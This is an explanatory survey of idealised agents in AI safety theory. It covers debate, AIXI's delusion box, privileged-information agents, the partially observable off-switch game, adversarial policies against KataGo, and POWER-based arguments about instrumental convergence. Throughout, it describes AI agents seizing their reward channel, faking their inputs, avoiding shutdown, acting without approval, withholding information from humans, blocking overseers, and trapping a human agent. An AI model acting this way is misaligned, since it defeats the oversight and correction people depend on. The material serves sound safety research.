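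Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars face the same asymmetry. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note that a single counterexample proves that a system violates a safety property, but proving that no failure exists may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. They add that confidence in a system rises as more sampling finds no failures. How much it should rise depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. A researcher could estimate this by planting a known exploit of similar length in the grid and counting how often the search finds it. Only a complete search can rule out exploits, and only up to the depth it covers.

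### Assuming optimal play

Theorists can avoid the weaknesses of any particular search by assuming a *search oracle*, a procedure that returns the best plan by unspecified means. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes this assumption to study a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisor. Two AI agents, each trying to win, take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

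The theory replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. The agents have unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. If one agent may offer an answer for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. Each further statement, with the two sides taking turns, moves one step up a hierarchy of harder classes. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the question's size, optimal play answers every question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

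The paper's example is counting the primes up to 2ⁿ. With n = 100, the judge could never check all the candidates, but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob picks such a half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks it. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply, so honesty is her best strategy under optimal play.

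This result shows that the judge's limited ability need not limit what the agents can be trained to answer, and it holds whatever learning algorithm produced them. But it depends heavily on Bob's ability. If Bob cannot count primes, he has to guess which half is false. Alice can arrange her lie so that only one half is false each time, so Bob has to guess right 100 times in a row to catch her, and his chance of doing so is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem does not cover agents that are very good but imperfect. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In their one experiment, which was far more modest, two agents competed to convince a classifier by revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

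Later work weakens some of the assumptions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if it is limited to strategies computable within a fixed time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) keeps the debaters unlimited and analyzes how much of the debate the judge has to read. For essentially the same class of problems, the number of transcript queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

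Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has ranked other proposals for supervising AI by the same method. Training a model to imitate a polynomial-time human reaches only P, because a perfect imitation can do no more than the original. Some proposals in which the human can consult the model while judging it reach every problem that any computer can solve. Reaching a large class also has a drawback, because the further the ideal agent is from anything that can be built, the less an argument about its behaviour applies to the system that training produces.

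### AIXI and the delusion box

The most extreme idealisation also removes the need to give the agent a world model. *AIXI*, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. It discards the programs that its experience contradicts, weights each remaining one by 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses such agents to reason about the limits of computable ones, because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy.

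They ask what such an agent would do if it could falsify its own inputs. Between the agent and the rest of the world they place a *delusion box*, a device that can change each observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes the box's program as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they maximise:

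| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its reward signal | Sets the signal permanently to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations, and preferably soon | Fakes the observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a stream that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Avoids constant use, since faked observations teach it nothing about the world |

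For the reinforcement-learning agent, they derive how confident it has to be that the box exists before it is certain to use it. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than p. Leaving it alone is worth less than pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the maximum reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two thirds if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9.

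Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the only alternative to the original agent is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output zero. The reinforcement-learning agent now gets the maximum reward at every step as long as its code stays intact, so it has the same best policy as an agent built only to survive. It still needs accurate information about the world to avoid threats. The prediction-seeking agent is worse off because it has to replace its observations to get its reward, and it can't watch for danger while doing so.

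According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel. Ring and Orseau add a comparison between goals. All four of their agents plan perfectly, so differences in behaviour come only from what each agent maximises. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes a proposed remedy that also depends on changing what the agent maximises. If the agent computes its utility from a model of the world instead of from its raw inputs, it gains nothing by faking those inputs. The remedy needs an accurate model, but an agent without one would fail in simpler ways, such as by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

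An analysis that assumes perfect planning can't show how much search or knowledge an agent needs before its behavior changes. Armstrong's table shows the search depth at which the robot first blocks the camera, and Branwen's levels show which piece of knowledge makes it attack the overseer, but an agent like AIXI has no such settings to lower. Ring and Orseau also assume that their agent has already explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be that the box exists, though discovering the box may be the hardest part for an agent that learns by trial and error.

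## Agents given information or powers that others lack

If researchers cannot build an agent clever enough to work out a secret, they can tell a weaker agent the secret. A *privileged-information agent* is given facts or access it would not ordinarily have, so that it can stand in for a system strong enough to get them by itself. Some of these agents see hidden parts of the state, such as another player's cards. Others can query another agent's policy to find out what that agent would do in any situation they choose. A researcher can also give an agent extra actions, such as walking through walls.

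### Perfect information as an upper bound

Let ω stand for everything that chance decides and the ordinary agent cannot see, and r(a, ω) for the total reward of plan a. The ordinary agent has to choose one plan for every ω. The informed agent sees ω first and can choose a different plan each time. For any plan a,

$$\max_{a'} r(a',\omega) \;\ge\; r(a,\omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega,$$

$$\text{so}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} r(a',\omega)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,\omega)\big].$$

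The second line holds for every plan, including the ordinary agent's best one, so the informed agent earns at least as much on average. If the ordinary agent learns things along the way, *a* stands for a policy instead of a fixed plan. The proof still works, because the informed agent could follow the same policy and ignore its extra information.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, turned this inequality into a general technique for decision problems too large to solve exactly, such as when to store and sell natural gas as prices change. An *information relaxation* drops the rule that decisions may depend only on what the decision-maker knows at the time. The analyst draws a random future, finds the best decisions for someone who knows that future, and averages the results over many draws. This gives an upper bound on what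 any policy can earn. Simulating an actual policy gives a lower bound, and if the two bounds are close, no other policy can do much better.

The same bound can put an upper limit on the harm a stronger agent could do. If an agent that sees everything can steal at most ten coins from a vault on average, an agent with the same actions but less information cannot steal more than ten on average.

### Two doors and a sensor

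A bound on the value an agent can achieve doesn't identify the strategies it could use. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent may open only one. Before choosing, it can give up 0.1 of its reward to use a sensor that shows where the prize is.

| Agent | Open a door at once | Use the sensor, then open | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.9 | Use the sensor |
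| Informed | 1 | 0.9 | Open at once |

The bound is correct, since 1 is more than 0.9. But the informed agent never uses the sensor, so a researcher who solved only for that agent would miss the ordinary agent's best plan. A very capable agent might use the sensor too, because it has a reason to skip it only if it is already more than 90% sure which door is right.

Every strategy used only to gain information disappears in this way, including testing whether an overseer is watching. Hiding and bluffing also disappear if the solver lets both sides see everything, because a bluff is worthless against an opponent who can see the bluffer's cards. An exact solution did include the robot that covered a sensor, but only because the environment's rules specified what a covered sensor fails to detect. A solver can find ways to hide from a mechanism whose blind spots are written into the rules, but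 not from a player it treats as all-seeing.

In a later review, *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, Brown and Smith (2022) warn that the bound is often quite weak unless the informed agent is penalized for using its extra knowledge. Their ideal penalty is the difference between what an action brings and what an ordinary agent would have expected from it. Opening the right door at once brings 1, while an ordinary agent would expect 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the agent keeps 0.5. Opening it after using the sensor carries no penalty, because by then an ordinary agent would also know which door is right. The informed agent now does best by using the sensor, and it earns exactly 0.9.

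Calculating this penalty requires the ordinary agent's optimal values, and finding those means solving the problem. Analysts therefore use approximate penalties. These still give valid bounds but may not restore the missing strategies.

### Strategy fusion in card games

Designers of bridge programs have worked on a version of this problem for decades. In *perfect information Monte Carlo*, a program deals out the unseen cards at random many times, solves each deal as if all the cards were face up, and plays the card with the best average result. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011) describes a bridge program, introduced in 1998, that reached expert level in card play with this method.

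In *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, Frank and Basin (1998) identified an error they called *strategy fusion*, which occurs when a solver chooses the best continuation for each possible deal of the cards separately. A real player cannot tell the deals apart and has to choose one continuation for all of them.

This loses reward in the doors example if the sensor is removed and the agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.8 and walking to the doors. The solver opens the right door in every sampled world, so it assigns walking a value of 1 and turns down the 0.8. But when the agent reaches the doors it has to guess, and it averages 0.5.

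If the agent has the sensor again and can also wait a step for free, the solver values the sensor at 0.9 and waiting at 1, because it assumes that the agent will know where the prize is at the next step anyway. The agent will keep waiting for as long as the rules allow. Such a solver's list of strategies can leave out useful plans, as in the original example, and can also include plans that no ordinary agent could carry out.

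*MAPLE* (2026) describes a second error, *non-locality*, which arises because the search ignores what the opponent knows. It also describes a remedy for strategy fusion, a form of tree search in which each node represents an *information set*, meaning all the situations that a player cannot tell apart, so the program has to choose one action for the whole set. In the example without the sensor, it would value walking to the doors at 0.5 and take the 0.8 instead. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) uses less computation and delays the point at which the solver treats the hidden cards as known. This improved play most in games where strategy fusion matters most.

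### An off switch when neither side knows everything

Hidden information also changes when an AI should let a human switch it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an AI assistant that shares its human's goals but is unsure what they are. It can act, shut itself down or wait for approval. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because a rational human who knows everything the assistant knows will make the better decision.

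*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. The state is random, and each side sees only part of it. The AI then acts, shuts down or waits. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the AI off. Both sides receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. The game lasts one round, and the human makes no mistakes.

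In one example the AI has to delete files using code from another program. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from running the code and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects 2 and approves. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then refuses with version 1.0 and approves with version 2.0, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies. The gain comes from the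 top left square, where the human would have refused good code because it might have been modern.

An AI that could also see the operating system would average 2 and would never need to ask. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a side that knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. A researcher who solved only for a fully informed AI would therefore learn nothing about when a less informed one asks for permission.

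Garber and colleagues found that the AI can wait less often when the human knows more or when the AI knows less, the opposite of what one might expect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full number, the AI runs one of two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In another example, an AI that fixes software bugs can tell whether there are few, some or many, and acts without asking only when there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it acts without asking in both cases.

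Letting the AI send messages can also make it wait less. The table below adapts an example from their proof, with all twelve combinations equally likely. The payoff for A3 and B3 is 1.5 instead of the original 1, because with a payoff of 1, an AI with two possible messages could do equally well by always waiting.

| | AI sees A1 | AI sees A2 | AI sees A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sees B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
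| Human sees B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Human sees B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Human sees B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best policy depends on how many different messages the AI can choose from before it acts:

| Messages available | What the AI does | Total over the twelve squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always waits, and the human approves only in B4 | 30 |
| Two | Reports A1 or A2 and waits, but acts alone in A3 | 39.5 |
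| Three | Reports what it sees and always waits | 41.5 |

With no messages, acting alone in A3 would give a total of 29.5, slightly less than always waiting. Two messages are most useful for separating A1 from A2, where a wrong approval carries a penalty of 10. That leaves no message for A3. If the AI also waited in A3, it would have to reuse one of the two messages, and the total would be 39.

Garber and colleagues scale the payoffs to make A3 as likely as they choose. One extra message can then change an AI that always waits into one that almost never waits.

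In each of these examples, the AI waits less because doing so gives the human a higher payoff, so its behaviour is not obviously a failure. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out part of what the human wants, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise that function could be a real concern. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

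If a human draws no conclusions from the AI's waiting, giving the human more information can lower their shared payoff, so the AI may have a reason to keep the human less informed. A solver that lets both sides see everything could never produce a strategy of withholding information.

### Querying an opponent's policy

In Go, both players see the whole board, but neither knows what the other will do next. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Such programs normally train by playing against themselves, and their tree search predicts the opponent's replies with their own neural network. At each of KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead queried KataGo's network for the move. The adversary had no access to the network's weights, and it played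 by the ordinary rules.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

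The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer assistance, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary needed privileged access to discover the strategy, but a person could use it without that access. In the two-door example, the informed agent's plan does depend on its privilege, because nobody can reliably open the right door at once without knowing where the prize is. Researchers can tell these cases apart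 by removing the privilege and checking whether the strategy still works.

In Branwen's version of the box-pushing problem, knowing the overseer's algorithm barely changed the robot's plan. That overseer follows a short rule, and the robot already knows its one obvious weakness. KataGo had a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited in three years of public use. Querying KataGo's policy was a practical way to find it, and anyone who can run a copy of a program can query it.

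KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against a newer KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences, each against a newly trained adversary. The defender searched 65,536 positions per move in every case below.

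| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks that the defender had trained on, but not against new variants. The variants look similar to humans, who find them about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched more.

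The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022), a doctoral thesis that also covers the Go attacks, reports a similar partial benefit from training a defender against a population of opponents.

Go is far too large to solve exactly, so these attacks show only that a defender can lose at least this badly. They also suggest that when a privileged agent finds an exploit, researchers should expect similar exploits and search again after every repair.

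### Extra actions

Adding actions cannot lower the best total an agent can earn, because all its old policies are still available. But it can remove a strategy from the list of optimal ones. The robot that covered the sensor earned 1.9 and could not slip both boxes past the sensor as one. With that extra action, it would earn 2 in a single step and have no reason to cover the sensor. A researcher who solved only for the more powerful robot might conclude that the sensor needs no protection. Solving the environment both with and without each extra action is safer.

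*Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, a proposal from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, suggests giving an agent extra actions during training to shape its goals. It addresses *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. For example, if an agent has to go round obstacles to reach a coin, training may reward the route so often that the agent comes to value the route itself. An agent that has only seen yellow coins may learn to pursue anything yellow.

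The post proposes giving the agent "superpowers" at some points in training. In a grid with a coin, it might teleport, walk through walls, move the coin or rewrite any square. It could then get the coin without the usual intermediate steps, so training would reward the coin itself. It could also create a yellow line, find that this earns no reward, and rule out yellowness as the goal. For agents that plan with a learned world model, the post suggests letting the agent rewrite the model directly to imagine its ideal world. Researchers could then reward it according to how good that world really is. The post describes an experiment to test the idea but reports no results.

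One reader objected that an agent able to move the coin to itself would learn to do only that, and would fail once it lost the power. The authors replied that the powers would not always be available, so the agent would also have to learn ordinary skills. Another reader worried that the agent might learn only when to use its powers, and not which outcomes to seek. The authors conceded that an agent could seek good outcomes while it has superpowers and behave badly otherwise, but they hoped that a single consistent goal would be simpler to learn.

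A third objection is that good behaviour at capability level 1, together with good behaviour on a small training set at level 2, may not carry over to what the commenter called "capability level 1 million". The commenter added that researchers can easily program only a few of the powers that a very powerful agent would have. The authors replied that an agent able to rewrite its world model can change anything in that world, but they accepted that it still could not improve itself. Armstrong's robot gives some support to the doubt that good behaviour carries over. It did what its designers wanted at eleven successive planning depths, but blocked the camera when it could plan one step further. However, its problem was a badly specified reward, not a badly learned goal.

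## Solving for many goals at once to measure power-seeking

Every environment so far has had a single reward function. Armstrong's robot blocked the camera because its reward came from boxes in the hole, and a robot with a different reward would have had a different plan. But people often don't know what future AI agents will want. The *instrumental convergence* thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve most goals. If so, agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means, and people can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its goal.

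Researchers can measure power-seeking in a small environment by keeping the rules fixed and varying the reward. They draw many reward functions at random, solve the environment for each one, and look at what the solutions have in common.

### What POWER measures

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and turn this into a number they call POWER. In their environments the agent collects a reward R(s) for each step it spends in state s. The POWER of a state is

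$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

The expectation E averages over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution. V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s if its goal is R, so the average is high when the agent can do well under many goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted total into a reward per step. For example, if the agent receives r at every step after the current one, its discounted total is γr + γ²r + … = γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r.

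Suppose a state leads directly to k *end states*, which the agent can enter but never leave. Each end state gives a fixed reward at every step, and these rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent goes to the best end state, so the POWER of the first state is the average of the highest of k draws. The k draws divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the highest draw is on average 1/(k + 1) below 1. POWER is therefore k/(k + 1).

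| End states within reach | POWER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.990 |

If the end states are several steps away, the same numbers hold as γ approaches 1, because the rewards on the way become a negligible part of the total.

POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the state it prefers. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in the lower of two states but has to leave the upper one after a single step. If the upper state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. With γ near 1, the lower state's POWER is 7/12, or about 0.58, compared with 0.67 if the agent could stay in either.

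### Most goals avoid the off switch

A robot at a fork can go left, which shuts it down and counts as a single end state, or right, which leads to two other end states. All three have independent random rewards, and γ is near 1. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal for two thirds of goals. With 99 end states on the right, it would be optimal for 99% of goals. None of the reward functions has a special term for survival. The robot avoids shutdown for most goals because the end state with the highest reward is usually on the right.

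This tendency grows with foresight. Suppose the path to the right first passes through a corridor with its own random reward c, and call the two end states' rewards a and b. Per step, shutdown is worth its reward s, and going right is worth (1 − γ)c + γ·max(a, b). Since s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that going right is better equals the average of that expression:

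$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{2\gamma}{3} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{6}$$

When γ is close to 0, the robot considers only the next reward, and shutdown is best for half of all goals. Going right is best for 58% of goals at γ = 0.5 and for 65% at γ = 0.9.

### Symmetry in place of a uniform draw

There is no good reason to think that an AI's goals come from a uniform distribution. Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems avoid this assumption by rearranging rewards instead of drawing them from a distribution. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the three end states, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the states on the right makes going right optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so goals that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour going right.

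The theorem compares two actions that lead into separate parts of the environment. If the options after the first action include a copy of all the options after the second, with the states relabelled, then the first action tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. "Tends to" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

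Exact copies are rare in complicated environments. A second theorem, for agents that maximise average reward (γ = 1), compares only the places where the agent can end up, such as end states and loops. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other final situations reachable. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions over those situations, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

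A state can have more POWER than another and still be the better choice under fewer goals, because POWER is an average and a few goals with very large gains can raise it. Suppose that a random tenth of all states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. One path leads to a choice of two end states, and the other leads into a long loop that the agent can't leave. The loop gives an average reward of about 0.1 per step under almost every goal. The pair of end states has a POWER of 0.19, the chance that at least one of them has a reward of 1. But under the other 81% of goals, both end states give no reward, so the loop is better. The theorem doesn't apply here because a long loop is not a copy of an end state.

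Turner and colleagues also note that their count weights every rearrangement equally, although people are more likely to specify some goals than others. Under an extreme distribution that rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER.

### Agents that do not optimise

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument doesn't need optimal agents. It needs only a decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. (Turner has since argued that trained agents need not be optimising their reward at all.)

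Their example reduces Pac-Man to three final outcomes: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. The first row below is a goal that favours death by the ghost, and each of the other two swaps the ghost's value with that of a fruit.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Agent that picks the best outcome | Agent that picks the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
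| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Ghost |

Each goal that leads a maximising agent to its death has two variants that lead it to survive. The same ratio holds for an agent that seeks the worst outcome under its own goal, and an agent that picks a final outcome at random also survives two times out of three. An agent that picks the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that a procedure that can be redirected in n distinct ways has at least n times as many settings that lead to the larger set of outcomes as to the smaller set.

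Picking a random outcome is very different from pressing random buttons. Turner and Tadepalli liken the two to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Reaching most outcomes takes skill, so an agent that presses random buttons in Pac-Man soon runs into a ghost.

Skill also makes a learning method retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to leave the first room to reach most of the screens. A deep Q-network, the kind of learner that slowly discovered box-pushing in Armstrong's grid, explores too poorly to leave that room, and changing the reward doesn't help. A method that can explore three more rooms will stay in the first room for the key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave for the sword if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and so more likely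 to produce agents that seek power.

Whether most goals favor survival depends on what the goals assign value to. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* dies unless its first move is down the ladder. If the goals assign values to the five possible first moves, four out of five lead the player to choose another move and die. If the goals assign values to final screens, most of them require going down. The same counting shows a tendency to survive only in the second case. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice. An AI that people can direct towards many results is more useful than one they can only direct towards many button presses.

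### A human agent beside a faster learner

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will gather resources at the expense of others, but their theorems involve only one agent. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) extended POWER to two agents in grids small enough to solve for each sampled goal.

They started with a single agent in a maze of 31 cells. With γ = 0.01, the agent barely looks beyond its next step, so the k/(k + 1) rule applies and POWER was highest at junctions. A dead end, where the agent can stay or leave, has a POWER of about 2/3, a corridor cell 3/4 and a junction with three exits 4/5. With γ = 0.99, POWER was highest near the centre of the maze, from which the agent can reach any cell quickly.

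These central cells have only a small advantage. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states lead to each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here. A far-sighted agent therefore loses little by taking a wrong turn it can reverse, but it can lose much more from a step it can't undo, such as shutdown.

In the two-agent experiments, one agent represents a human and the other an AI. The human agent first finds its best policy for each sampled goal while the AI agent moves at random. Those policies are then fixed, and the AI agent finds its best response to each. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour is effectively constant while it learns. The human agent's POWER is the average value its fixed policies achieve against the AI agent's best responses.

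On a three-by-three grid, whether the AI's freedom of movement helped or hurt the human agent depended on how their goals were related. When both agents always had the same goal, the human agent's POWER was 0.9139 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.9206 with the positions swapped, so the human agent gained more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. When the goals were unrelated, the human agent had less POWER wherever the AI had more options, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all positions was about −0.5. The correlation rose to zero only when the agents had the same goal in about 20% of draws.

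In the maze, again with unrelated goals, Harris and simonsdsuo also tried a rule that stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER:

| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule brought the interests of short-sighted agents slightly closer together, since neither wanted to stand next to the other and lose a move. It made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The AI had the most POWER when it was two steps away from trapping the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and the human agent had unusually little POWER in the same positions. The value of trapping appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, according to an informal observation from unpublished runs. *Summary of the sequence*,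 an overview of these experiments, concludes that agents with unrelated final goals tend to compete unless someone tries to align them.

How far this conclusion extends depends on what the sampled goals reward. Each reward function assigns a separate random reward to every combination of the two agents' positions. The human agent's reward therefore depends as much on the AI's position as on its own, which alone is enough to produce some conflict. Suppose the human agent looks one step ahead and has two moves. If the AI can't move, the human agent picks the better of two rewards and has a POWER of 2/3. If the AI also has two moves, each human move leads to one of two rewards, and the human agent can only choose the move with the better average. Its POWER falls to about 0.62, exactly as it would if the AI moved at random.

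If each agent cared only about its own position and they could pass through each other, neither would affect the other's POWER. An AI that doesn't care about the human's position also has much less reason to trap the human, except to keep the human out of its way. The experiments are therefore most relevant to agents with goals for something they share, such as a house or a planet.

An AI designed to help can also cause conflict. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) put several people in a grid with an AI assistant that maximised one person's *empowerment*, an older measure of how much an agent can control its environment. The assistant could significantly reduce another person's control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective that combines everybody's ability to pursue many possible goals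 into one total that gives weight to equality. It computes this total by working backwards through a model of the world.

### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

Even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that AI agents will take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
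- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs the third claim, while the usual arguments support only the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

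The gap between the first two claims is smaller for an optimal agent, because its reward function already includes everything it values, such as any scruple about robbing banks. But the random goals in the fork example almost never contain such scruples, because a scruple lowers the value of every outcome the agent reaches by harming someone, whereas independent draws give each outcome an unrelated value.

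Adding a scruple to the fork shows how much difference it makes. Suppose the robot can go right only by disabling its off switch, and its goal gives every outcome reached that way a penalty of p per step. The share of goals that still favour going right is

$$\frac{2}{3} - p + \frac{p^3}{3}$$

With p = 0.1, 57% of goals favour disabling the switch. The share falls to half at p ≈ 0.17 and to 21% at p = 0.5, so a moderate penalty is enough to reverse the majority, though many goals still favour disabling it. With 99 end states on the right instead of two, the best of them is worth about 0.99 on average, so a penalty of 0.17 would still leave about 82% of goals in favour.

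Thorstad makes three objections to the 2021 theorem. The first is that it gives a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, which matters if they are already trying to disempower humanity, but little reason to think they would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources in ways that harm everyone else. An agent could put itself in the best position to achieve its goals and then use that position to save whales.

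The second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the fork example, if Dreamland has 98 states and the rest of the world has two end states, the best outcome lies in Dreamland for 98% of goals. The theorem would then predict that most agents go there voluntarily, and designers could make AI safe by building a Dreamland. Thorstad accepts that a sensible agent might see the 98 states as nearly the same and value them nearly equally, but points out that this reply gives up the counting argument. If adding states to Dreamland doesn't make agents want to enter it, then the fact that shutdown is only one state can't by itself explain why they would avoid it.

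This is a serious problem for any measure that counts states, because whoever builds the environment decides which differences count as separate states. An advocate of the theorem can respond that real goals distinguish many more outcomes in the outside world than in a room full of imaginary sheep. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents will value, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

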